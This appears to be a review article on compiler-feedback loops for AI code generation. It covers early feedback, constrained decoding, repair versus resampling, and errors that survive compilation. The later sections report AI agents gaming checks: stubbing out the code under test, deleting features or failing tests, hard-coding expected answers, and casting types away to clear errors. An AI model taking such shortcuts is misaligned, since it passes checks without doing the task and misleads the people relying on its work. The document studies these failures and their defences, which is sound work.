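**Why a good beginning passes.** A false alarm would make the model throw away correct code, so the tool must never reject a beginning that could still become a valid program. Let L be the set of programs that the compiler accepts, c the text so far, w any continuation, and S(c) the artificially completed version. The requirement is

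$$\text{if } cw \in L \text{ for some } w, \text{ then } S(c) \in L.$$

If the compiler rejects S(c), no continuation can make the program compile. The tool ensures this by adding nothing that could itself cause an error. The compiler checks finished statements as it would in any complete version of the program. The tool either drops an unfinished fragment or keeps only the parts that every continuation would also contain, and its placeholders fit any type. It also ignores errors that later code could resolve, such as a missing function that the model may define further down, and checks for them again at the end.

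The researchers proved this property for a small formal model of Rust in the proof checker Lean, and they give an informal argument for each construct in the full language. The tool can still accept a beginning that has no valid continuation. If the language model had written `queue.zz` and no function began with `zz`, the artificial version would compile anyway. Such a miss does little harm, because a later check can catch the error.

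The study compared ordinary feedback, which arrives after a file is complete, with a loop that also gave early feedback. Seven models worked on two sets of tasks, with the same limit on restarts for both loops. On average, 20.7% of the programs still failed to compile with ordinary feedback, compared with 13.1% when early feedback was added. The average report shrank from 13.8 diagnostics to 5.5. Ordinary feedback took 233 seconds longer than no feedback, while the loop with early feedback took only 135 seconds longer because the models finished fewer files that could not compile.

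The table shows the tasks with recently updated Rust libraries, in percent:

| Model | Compiler errors, ordinary | Compiler errors, early | Tests passed, ordinary | Tests passed, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.3 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.7 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.0 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 71.7 |
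| Qwen 3.5 397B | 21.7 | 15.0 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 41.7 |

Each model attempted 30 tasks twice, so the improvement for Claude Opus 4.8 is four more programs that compile and one more that passes its tests. GLM 5.2 gained the most. The smallest model gained nothing and often repeated the same faulty beginning after a restart, perhaps because it had never seen feedback in this form. The study compares complete procedures, so it doesn't separate the effect of shorter reports from that of earlier ones.

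The tool usually finds an error within a few lines, but in the slowest quarter of cases it took at least 25 lines. Of these slow cases, 63.8% involved unresolved names or imports and another 26.7% involved missing functions. These are the errors to expect when a model invents calls. The tool is slow to report them because it must avoid false alarms. If the model writes `Queue::new`, the compiler can't yet be sure that the call is wrong, because Rust allows a program to attach new functions to a library's types later in the file.

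The early feedback therefore works best once the model has found the right function but is getting its arguments wrong. In principle, a tool could also reject some invented names immediately. For instance, a program can't add functions to the library's own module, so a call to a nonexistent `tinqueue::connect()` is wrong regardless of the code that follows.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents errors instead of reporting them. Before choosing each token, the software removes every candidate that would make a valid program impossible. Suppose a model is about to write the pandas call `sort_values` for a polars table, and the software has a list of polars functions. The software allows `sort`, which is on the list, but then blocks `_values`. The model will probably continue with an opening bracket instead, which calls the right function.

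In monitor-guided decoding, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2023, an analysis tool works out which names are valid after a dot, and the software blocks the rest. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends the checks to types, for part of TypeScript. This reduced compiler errors by 74.8% on one set of short programming problems and by 56.0% on another. A perfect syntax filter alone would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%, so most of the models' compiler errors were not syntax errors.

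Such a filter could be very effective against arbitrary names, since it removes invented ones before they can affect later code. But it doesn't stop a name that exists in both libraries with different meanings, like `filter` in pandas and polars. The model also gets no explanation and can't go back. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message, and then tries to use the reference. The error becomes certain only at the last step, when the filter blocks a single dot. The right repair is to make a copy two lines earlier, but the model can only continue from the dot, so it has to write something unnatural. With a diagnostic, it can change the earlier line.

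Constrained decoding also takes a lot of work to implement, because the filter has to check unfinished programs and can't simply call the existing compiler. The checking part of Rust's compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code, and no such filter seems to exist for the full language. The tool for generative compilation took about 5,000 lines, plus some 3,000 to connect it to the models. A filter also needs control over how the model samples tokens, which outside users of closed models such as Claude generally don't have, whereas any model that accepts text can receive an error message.

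## How much do the loops recover, and is it the feedback or the extra attempts?

A compile-and-repair loop gives a model both error messages and extra attempts. Most studies measure their combined effect, which can be very large.

### Updated Rust libraries

To build UpdatedAPI, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues started with the 100 most downloaded Rust libraries that had released a new version in the previous six months. GPT-5.3 Codex picked out those whose public functions had changed and wrote realistic programs that needed those functions. The researchers checked the 30 programs by hand and removed the code that used the new interface. The model being tested has to write the whole file again, including about six function bodies on average, and about three tests check the result.

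Seven models, all released before August 2026, attempted each task twice without feedback and twice with up to 15 rounds of compiler errors. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Did not compile, no feedback | Did not compile, feedback | Passed tests, no feedback | Passed tests, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7 | 6.7 | 43.3 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 58.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 76.7 |
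| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65.0 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 73.3 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 68.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90.0 | 43.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |

With feedback, Opus 4.8 passed the tests in 51 of its 60 attempts instead of 26. The smallest Qwen model with feedback did slightly better than Opus 4.8 without it.

The changed functions did not cause all of these failures, because models also make ordinary Rust mistakes. The study did not repeat the tasks with the old library versions, so we can't tell how many failures the changes caused. In its other set of tasks, translating difficult C files into Rust, Opus 4.8 failed to produce a compiling program about as often (51.8%), and feedback reduced the failure rate to 7.5%. So the loop repairs many kinds of Rust errors, not only wrong calls to recently changed libraries.

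### A rare language

Li and Krishnamachari tested GPT-5 on the 56 Idris exercises of Exercism, a website for practising programming languages. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris repositories, compared with 24 million for Python. GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 shared exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, but only 22 of 56 in Idris. The researchers then tried several kinds of help, each applied separately to the unsolved exercises:

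| Help | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests reported by Exercism, one round | 27 |
| Failed tests reported by Exercism, five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common errors, which GPT-5 wrote from its own failures | 30 |
| The official Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

The gains Li and Krishnamachari report (4, 7, 11 and 31 exercises) imply a starting point of 23 rather than 22, and they also count 33 unsolved exercises. The difference of one exercise hardly matters here.

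Despite the language's strict types, type mismatches made up only 11 of the 355 compiler errors in the first round. Undefined names accounted for 123, and ambiguous expressions for another 111, often because a name in the program clashed with one in the standard library. Other common problems were functions that a module does not make public (36) and missing modules (15). Most of these errors concern what exists and where, which a compiler can check exactly.

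In one exercise, the program must answer remarks like a bored teenager. GPT-5's first version had syntax errors and missing imports, and it called helper functions that did not exist. Five rounds later, GPT-5 had removed unsupported imports and written its own versions of the helpers, and the program passed every test.

The table overstates the advantage of compiler errors over the manual, since the manual did not come with 20 rounds of repair. But five rounds of Exercism's reports solved no more exercises than one round did, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the jump to 54. Li and Krishnamachari also warn that some solutions may have been in GPT-5's training data. If so, the feedback might have helped the model recall Idris code rather than learn anything new.

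### Many attempts against one

Kjellberg and colleagues tested models on C tasks from the website RosettaCode and found that access to a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The share rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 18.0% to 97.4% for Qwen 3 4B. But the researchers concede that models with a compiler had five attempts and models without one had a single attempt, and they suggest giving both five.

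The large gain for Qwen 3 4B may also have little to do with the content of the error messages. Its first and second answers hardly resembled each other, differing by an average of 338 lines, so many of the first answers were probably not C programs.

Some results lack a first-attempt baseline. Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues (2026), in *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests*, used a repair loop to write tests for AMD's openSIL firmware and obtained compiling tests for 73 of 76 functions. We can't tell from that number alone how many would have compiled on the first attempt.

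The UpdatedAPI results have the same weakness as the RosettaCode study. Without feedback, Opus 4.8 wrote 60 programs, two for each of 30 tasks, and 26 passed. Those 26 could cover as few as 13 tasks, in which case the second attempt added nothing, or as many as 26, in which case two attempts solved 86.7% of the tasks, more than the 85.0% of attempts that succeeded with the loop. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and anyone could calculate it from the evaluation results that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues have released. For the smallest Qwen model, two attempts could have solved at most 20% of the tasks, well below the loop's 48.3%. But the loop allowed 15 repairs, and the published rates do not show how many tasks a similar number of fresh attempts would have solved.

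A fair comparison gives repair loops and resampling the same budget. In resampling, the model writes several independent programs, and the compiler and tests identify one that works. Resampling also depends on the compiler, but only to check whether each program passes. Any advantage a repair loop has over resampling comes from showing the model its earlier program and the error messages.

### Equal budgets on familiar tasks

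*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares self-repair with independent sampling on Python problems with tests. A model that writes n programs and then r repairs of each produces up to n + nr programs, so the baseline is n + nr independent samples.

The outcome depended on how the budget was split between first attempts and repairs. On 300 problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as resampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each. With the best split, it did 8% better than resampling. More varied first attempts helped consistently, while more repairs of the same program usually weren't worth the extra computation. The benefit was larger on hard problems. GPT-3.5 gained little overall, but up to 34% on competition-level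 problems.

Olausson and colleagues think the models struggled mainly because they could not work out what was wrong with their programs. When people's explanations of the errors replaced GPT-4's own, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A stronger model's explanations also helped a weaker one.

Verma, who compared starting afresh with seeing the failed program, also separated the parts of the feedback. One prompt contained the failed program and only a bare statement that it was wrong, which served as a placebo. Another replaced this statement with the test output, including the failing input and the expected result. The table gives the percentage of the 378 tasks solved after up to eight retries:

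| Qwen2.5-Coder | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and placebo | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

With feedback, the smallest model gained 12.2 points over its first attempt. Fresh attempts gained 18.3 points and used about half as many tokens, so a comparison with the first attempt alone doesn't show that feedback caused the gain. For all three models, the difference in results between the test output and the placebo was small enough to be chance. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) likewise argues that repair should be compared with fresh sampling that has the same output budget.

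Repair may work better in stronger models. When Verma added two DeepSeek models, the harm from seeing a failed program shrank steadily as the models' first attempts improved. Arimbur, who tested models from 2024 and 2025, also found that repair becomes a better choice than resampling as models get more capable. But all the repairs in that study used a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of tokens. Resampling needs some randomness to produce different attempts, so the two methods differed in randomness as well as feedback.

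### Why an unfamiliar interface could be different

The Python tasks above mostly need functions that are well covered in the models' training data. If an attempt fails, the next one can succeed by taking a better approach, without any new information. With an unfamiliar interface, the model may lack a fact that retrying cannot supply.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program depends on m arbitrary facts about a library, and the model guesses each one correctly with probability q. If all the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of k fresh programs is right is

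$$1 - (1 - q^m)^k$$

The `tinqueue` program needed three such facts to compile: the name `open`, the second argument and its type. If the model guesses each correctly one time in five, a fresh program gets all three right once in 125 tries, and 16 fresh programs have about a 12% chance of including a correct one. A loop whose error messages reveal one fact per round needs at most three repairs. For a familiar library, where the model might get each fact right nine times in ten, at least one of two fresh programs is correct 93% of the time, so error messages can add little.

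Real guesses are not independent, which probably makes resampling even less effective. Churilov's five models all invented the same 104 package names, so one model asked 16 times may well repeat the same wrong name. Real error messages are also less reliable than the ones in this calculation, which makes the loop less effective too.

### Retrying without the messages in COBOL

The COBOL study by Dau and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because it includes a group of models that revised their programs without any compiler feedback. The tasks were 146 Python problems translated into COBOL, a language with little public code. With compiler feedback, models could make up to three repairs. The figures are percentages:

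| Model | Compiles, first attempt | Compiles, revised without messages | Compiles, revised with messages | Passes, first attempt | Passes, revised without messages | Passes, revised with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 55.2 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.5 | 43.2 | 64.4 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 54.8 | 95.9 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 29.5 |

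The compiler's messages account for between 61% and 82% of the improvement in the compile rate, depending on the model, and between 66% and 86% of the improvement in the pass rate. These shares are what remains after subtracting the gain from revision without messages.

These shares are probably too high. The models without messages revised their own failed programs, which in Verma's experiments worked worse than starting again. They also seem not to have been told whether their programs compiled, so they could break one that already did. Comparing against fresh attempts, with the compiler used to choose among them, would probably give the messages a smaller share.

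The remaining errors fit the idea that a message helps most when it contains the missing fact. References to undefined variables and other undefined objects fell from 11.4% of all compiler errors to 3.1% after repair, while misused built-in functions remained among the most common errors. In one program, a model wrote `WS-N MOD 2` to get the remainder of a division, as some other languages allow. The correct COBOL form is `FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)`, but the compiler reported only a syntax error and an unexpected identifier.

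### Instructions for a robot arm

An equal-budget test with a specialised interface gave a less expected result. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write Python programs that control a simulated robot arm through a documented API. They collected 252 failed programs for lifting and stacking cubes and allowed five retries for each, with the simulator reset to its starting position every time.

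After each failure, the software assigned one of 14 labels to the problem and added the matching instructions to the prompt. If the robot had grasped an object without lifting it, for example, the added instruction was to call `lift(name, height=0.1)` after the grasp. The model then wrote a new program from a prompt that did not include the failed one.

| Information for the retries | Failures recovered |
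|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Instructions for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different failure in the same task | 86.1% |
| The same fixed instructions every time | 86.1% |
| Instructions for the failure that occurred, with the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

The instructions beat resampling by 17 points, or about 15 points when both methods had the same number of tokens. But they worked just as well when they described the wrong failure, so the model seems to have benefited from general advice about the task rather than from learning what had gone wrong.

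If so, the advice should also help before any failure. On 700 new scenes, fixed instructions in the first prompt raised the success rate of the first attempt from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the researchers also changed some other wording. After six attempts, the fixed instructions had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% for instructions matched to each failure, a difference that could be due to chance.

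The advice could also reduce recovery. One task required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, but the instructions were to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5% with these instructions, compared with 97.5% with resampling. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, resampling and matched instructions recovered the same 52 of 55 failures in the stacking task, so the instructions had almost no room to improve on resampling.

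These results don't transfer directly to compiler errors. A label such as "failed grasp" is coarse, and the same few rules apply to most programs for picking up a cube. An error message about the second argument of `Queue::open` contains a fact about one function, which a message about another function would not provide. Still, the experiment shows that beating resampling doesn't prove that a model uses the details of its feedback.

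### Learning from errors on earlier tasks

Feedback can also help a model with later tasks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, built MemCoder, which keeps notes on what happened when earlier programs ran. It stores working examples and warnings for single functions, pairs of functions used together, and whole tasks. For each new task, MemCoder adds the relevant notes and the library's documentation to the prompt.

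MemCoder was tested on the ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks that Zhang and colleagues had written for recent libraries. With documentation alone, one model caused a type error by calling the ndonnx function `greater_equal` on ordinary data. MemCoder had a note from an earlier failure that said to convert the data with `asarray` first, and the program that followed this advice passed. Across five models and three ways of retrieving documentation, the notes raised pass@1 by an average of 18.41 points.

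The study also reports success with five attempts, so it is possible to compare the effect of the notes with the effect of more tries. These are the percentages for the three smaller models with the simplest retrieval method:

| Model and tasks | One attempt, no notes | Five attempts, no notes | One attempt, notes | Five attempts, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NdonnxEval | 25.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 56.9 |
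| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NumbaEval | 23.2 | 48.1 | 32.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NdonnxEval | 11.5 | 24.6 | 34.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NumbaEval | 6.3 | 19.5 | 46.0 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NdonnxEval | 25.5 | 46.7 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NumbaEval | 11.0 | 34.4 | 27.9 | 48.1 |

With five attempts, the models scored higher with notes than without them in all six rows. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 31.7 points higher on NdonnxEval with five attempts and notes than with one attempt and no notes. Five attempts without notes would have gained it 17.4 points, so the notes account for the other 14.3, or 45% of the gain. In the other rows, the notes' share ranges from 9% (Qwen on NumbaEval) to 79% (Llama on NumbaEval).

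Not all of this share reflects knowledge of the library. When Li and colleagues removed the notes on whole tasks, Llama's single-attempt score on NumbaEval fell from 46.0% to 15.9%, so Llama was probably reusing solutions to similar tasks. For the larger GLM-4-Plus, the notes on single functions mattered most, and removing them lowered its score on the same tasks from 71.1% to 53.5%.

Storing feedback does not always help either. ReMem, a general-purpose memory system, received the same documentation and the same kind of execution feedback, but scored below plain retrieval in all six combinations of small model and task set. MemCoder makes extra model calls to analyse its failures, so giving each method the same number of attempts does not equalise the computation they use.

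*ExploraCoder* (2024) collects feedback before writing the final program. It divides a task into steps, writes a little code for each and runs it to find out how the unfamiliar functions behave. This is meant to stop mistakes from accumulating, whereas ordinary repair starts with a complete program that may already contain several.

### Code for new chips

New AI accelerator chips, often called NPUs, run small specialised programs known as kernels. Writing these kernels is a hard test of how much a model can learn from its own errors. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), models struggle with them because public NPU kernels are much scarcer than kernels for graphics chips, and because the programmer has to control details such as memory alignment and the timing between different parts of the chip.

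General-purpose models rarely succeed at writing complex kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips without adaptation, according to research cited in *Beyond Experience* (2026). Some developers train models on examples for a particular chip. Others leave the model unchanged and combine retrieved information with execution feedback and repeated repair, as *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) describes. For AMD's chips, *NPUEval* (2025) found that compiler feedback and retrieved examples enabled models to write kernels that process several numbers at once. The models received both kinds of help together, so this result does not isolate the effect of feedback.

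*Beyond Experience* also identifies a gap that more rounds may not close. A system that learns only from its own attempts can learn only about techniques it has tried. If a kernel needs a chip feature that the model never tries, that feature is unlikely to appear in any error message. Programming guides, installed header files and the manufacturer's own code can fill this gap.

### How quickly the gains fade

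The first few repairs bring most of the benefit, as in the tests of repair limits. In the RosettaCode study, 14 of the 16 models produced at least 92% of their compiling programs within three attempts. On the COBOL tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 16.4% to 29.5% with up to three repairs, and to 30.1% with up to five. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth repairs, and five rounds took 17 times as long as a single attempt.

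Resampling without feedback also helps less in later rounds, so this pattern doesn't show that feedback stops being useful. Verma found that the first two retries produced about half of the possible gain, whether or not the model saw feedback. The easy tasks are solved first, leaving harder ones for later rounds.

The Idris results suggest that unfamiliar interfaces need more attempts. Li and Krishnamachari's regression predicts about nine attempts for a 50-line Idris solution, although length explains only 14% of the variation in attempts. The exercises that took the most attempts were mostly ones the model had not solved with either the manuals or Exercism's test reports.

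### The share that belongs to the feedback

For ordinary Python tasks, feedback accounts for little or none of the gain. Resampling matched or beat repair with Verma's small models, and in the 2023 study, repair's advantage over resampling with GPT-4 on the APPS problems was at most 8%.

For unfamiliar interfaces, it seems reasonable to estimate that compiler messages account for a third to three quarters of the loop's gain. The COBOL results point to the upper part of this range but probably overstate the messages' contribution, while most of the MemCoder results fall between 37% and 79%. The estimate rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies compares a compiler loop with an equal number of fresh attempts on a library missing from the model's training data.

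The share probably also varies with the model. Opus 4.8 passed the UpdatedAPI tests in 43.3% of its single attempts, so a few more attempts might have solved many of the remaining tasks. The smallest Qwen model passed in only 10% and had more to gain from the compiler's feedback.

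## What does code that compiles still get wrong?

A compiler has no information about what the user wanted, so a program can compile and still be wrong. The table shows the first check that can reveal each kind of mistake, in Rust and in Python without a type checker. The parser checks the grammar, and name lookup finds the definition of each name.

| Mistake | Example | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
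| Broken syntax | A missing bracket | Parser | Parser |
| Invented function | `Queue::new` in `tinqueue` | Name lookup | Execution |
| Wrong type | Text in place of a path | Type checker | Execution |
| Breaking a rule that no signature expresses | Using a connection before opening it | Execution | Execution |
| Wrong result | Two matrices in the wrong order | Tests | Tests |
| Missing step | Never calling `commit`, so jobs don't reach the disk | Tests that reopen the queue | Tests that reopen the queue |
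| Unsafe library version | A release with a known security flaw | None | None |

A C++ exercise in *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) includes two kinds of mistake. One program did not compile because it used the name `number` for both a variable and a function. A program can also compile but still accept the phone number 223-156-7890, which is invalid because the middle group may not begin with 0 or 1. Only a test with such a number would reveal this mistake.

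### Where the compiler has less to check

In Python, a call to an invented function can go unnoticed for months if it runs only after a rare event, such as a lost connection. A separate type checker finds some of these errors earlier, but its results only roughly predict whether a program works. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs for 724 Python tasks, then installed the libraries and ran a type checker and the tests. The libraries installed and the type checker found no errors in 77% of the tasks, but only about half of those programs passed the tests. Of the programs that failed either earlier check, more than a third passed the tests anyway. A repair loop that returned every type error to the model would have tried to fix some programs that already worked.

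The loop is even less effective for programs that call web services. The address of a service is written as text, and the compiler doesn't check whether it is correct. Only a reply from the service can reveal a wrong address. Running the program repeatedly may send real messages or change real data, so developers often test against an imitation of the service, which may contain the same wrong assumptions as the program.

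The compiler can't help when a function keeps its signature but changes its behaviour. If a new version of a library measured waiting times in milliseconds instead of seconds, `wait(30)` would still compile. *RustEvo^2* (2025) tested older models, such as DeepSeek-V3, on several kinds of changes to Rust libraries, and the models did worst on changes in behaviour. The paper gives their average pass@1 on these tasks as 38.0% in one place and 42.1% in another, compared with 67.4% for functions that had moved from experimental to stable.

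### How many compiling programs work?

In the published results for UpdatedAPI, the tasks with recently changed Rust libraries, 48.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's programs compiled without feedback and 43.3% passed the tests. About 90% of the compiling programs (26 of 29) therefore passed. With compiler feedback, 93.3% compiled and 85.0% passed, so the share was about 91% (51 of 56).

The main difficulty seems to have been writing valid Rust that fitted the new interface. Opus 4.8's programs were usually correct once they compiled, even though the loop returned only compiler errors and no test results.

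However, different tasks compile in the two conditions. The 29 programs that compiled without help probably came from the easier tasks, while the 56 that compiled with feedback include harder ones, so the similar shares don't show that feedback left the correctness of any particular program unchanged. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also checked each task with only about three tests, so some programs that passed may contain mistakes.

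The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks:

| Tasks and model | Compiling programs that passed, first attempt | Compiling programs that passed, after compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| UpdatedAPI, Opus 4.8 | 90% | 91% |
| UpdatedAPI, all seven models | 93% | 90% |
| C-to-Rust translation, Opus 4.8 | 66% | 66% |
| COBOL, GPT-4o | 39% | 31% |

The translation tasks involve much more program logic, and the researchers deliberately made them hard by keeping only the 20 libraries that the strongest models had not translated without feedback. In the COBOL study by Dau and colleagues, feedback raised GPT-4o's compile rate by 54 percentage points but its pass rate by only 13, so anyone looking only at the compile rate would greatly overestimate what the loop achieved.

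### Repairs that satisfy the compiler but not the task

A single compiler error can have several repairs that the compiler accepts, as *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) points out. If a program uses an undefined variable, a model can remove the error by defining the variable properly, defining it with a meaningless value, or deleting the code that uses it.

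Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) documented an extreme case in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked models to write small programs that feed random inputs to parts of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and look for crashes. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote one program for each of 740 places in the code. Of these, 473 compiled at first, and all 740 compiled after up to three rounds of compiler feedback.

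But only 289 of the 740 could link, meaning combine with the other compiled code into a program that runs. When the compiler reported a missing part of Autoware, the model had often removed the reference to it and written a stub, an empty stand-in with the right names. Many of the programs that did link were also testing stubs. All 37 crashes across the experiment's conditions were in code that a model had written, not in Autoware.

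Haque and colleagues call this "stub convergence". They recommend linking against the real software and checking at run time that the program reaches the intended functions. Their baseline, a simple script without a language model, produced 740 programs that all compiled but tested none of Autoware's logic.

Agents also delete the feature that contains the problem. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source software, such as a data module that imported code from the web interface. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tried to repair each change five times. The agents worked either alone or with reports from CodeAssure, a commercial rule checker, and in one condition the checker also reported any new file that the agent had removed. The table shows how many of the 125 runs per model cleared the violations by removing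 the feature:

| Model | Alone | Checker's reports | Reports and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Working alone, Fable 5.1 got rid of the violations in 80% of its runs but properly repaired them in only 45%. The deletion check mostly turned removals into repairs, though it raised the cost per change by 13–42%. It also missed cases where the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour that the change was meant to add, which happened in 21 Python repairs across all the conditions.

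These agents had no compiler, so the rates may differ in a compile-and-repair loop. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the finding that agents delete features doesn't depend on the checker being good.

An incomplete error report can make a repair worse. In one case from the study, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. Haiku 4.5 repaired just that call in four of five runs. Without the checker, it had repaired the problem every time. Rust's compiler would normally report all four calls, but a Python program stops at the first broken call it reaches.

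Models can also cast a type away by telling the compiler to treat a value as a different type without checking it. In TypeScript, `as unknown as` does this. One model used it to treat a value as a `window.Window` in ArkTS, a stricter relative of TypeScript, and the compiler rejected it because ArkTS bans the `unknown` type. In other languages, a project's automated checks can be set to reject new casts of this kind. It is unclear how often models use casts specifically to clear an error.

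If the loop also runs tests, an agent can get the test suite to pass without fixing the code. Wynter cites earlier reports of agents that deleted or edited failing tests, or wrote the expected answers directly into the program. Making the test files read-only prevents the edits, and a second set of hidden tests can reveal the hard-coded answers.

### Installing a package to clear an error

Suppose an agent is working on a program that uses a private library, `tinqueue`, which hasn't been set up on that machine. The compiler reports that it can't find `tinqueue`, and the agent may respond by running `cargo add tinqueue`, which looks for a package of that name in Rust's public registry. If there isn't one, the command fails and the error remains. If an attacker has published a package under that name, the error disappears, and the package can run harmful code as soon as the agent compiles the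 program again.

The same thing can happen with an invented package name, though in this example the name is correct and only the source is wrong. Churilov's rates of invented packages don't show how often this happens in a loop, because the models in that study only answered questions and couldn't install anything.

The Decoder says researchers recommend precautions such as checking every package name before using it, testing generated code in an isolated environment, and using lockfiles and hashes. A lockfile records the exact version of each package, and a hash is a fingerprint that shows whether the package's contents have changed. Both protect packages that someone has already approved, but neither shows that a new package is safe. For an agent, allowing installation only from an approved list is probably better.

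A real package can also be a security risk if the model picks an old version. Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and required them to write a version number next to each library they imported. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. About 11% of the library references had no matching release, mostly because the model had made up a plausible version number.

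The vulnerability rates are probably higher than for Python code in general, because the researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also assumed the latest release when a library had no version number, so the models did not choose all of the vulnerable versions.

The typical version the models chose was between 9 and 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because older releases appear in more of the training data. Most of the vulnerabilities were also public before the cutoff.

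The models answered once, without a repair loop, and a loop would solve only part of the problem. If a version doesn't exist, Python's installer reports an error and lists the versions that do. A vulnerable version installs normally, so the model gets no message prompting it to choose another.

Repairing a failed installation doesn't seem to add much risk in itself. Wang and colleagues took programs whose libraries had no known vulnerabilities but would not install, and tried neighbouring versions of those libraries. Of the 746 programs this made installable, only five gained a vulnerability.

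Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions hardly helped. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of affected tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Supplying a vetted version of each library in the prompt lowered the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. It also made the programs more likely to run, mainly because more of the libraries installed. On the tasks with tests, Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7.3% to 45.9%.

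### Are invented calls the least dangerous mistakes?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that people worry too much about invented functions, because running the code produces an error that the user or an agent can pass back to the model. Ordinary prose has no such automatic check. Willison considers mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch more dangerous, especially as generated code tends to look tidy and convincing. He therefore recommends running the code and trying it out by hand, rather than relying on reading it or on automated tests.

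In his reply, *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Chris Krycho accepts this ranking but disagrees that people should stay confident when they see an invented call. He argues that if a model makes the obvious mistakes, it is reasonable to be suspicious of the rest of its work.

Willison wrote that people who find reviewing generated code slower than writing their own have neglected their reviewing skills. A commenter in an online discussion of the post objected that the effort of a review also depends on how well the reviewer knows and trusts the author.

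The evidence mostly supports Willison's ranking. When strong models could explore a set of functions directly, wrong beliefs about what the functions do caused far more failures than invented names. Two important exceptions are invented packages that an attacker has published and invented calls in rarely used parts of a Python program.

Krycho's argument depends on whether mistakes the compiler catches go together with mistakes it misses, and the connection looks weak on the UpdatedAPI tasks. Without feedback, only six of the small Qwen 3.5 9B's 60 programs compiled, but all six passed their tests. With feedback, 34 compiled and 29 of those (85%) passed, not far below Opus 4.8's 91%. The small model made far more errors that the compiler could catch, but its compiling programs were nearly as reliable. With so few programs and tests, this is only weak evidence against Krycho, and it may not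 hold for tasks with more complicated logic.

### Loops that never converge

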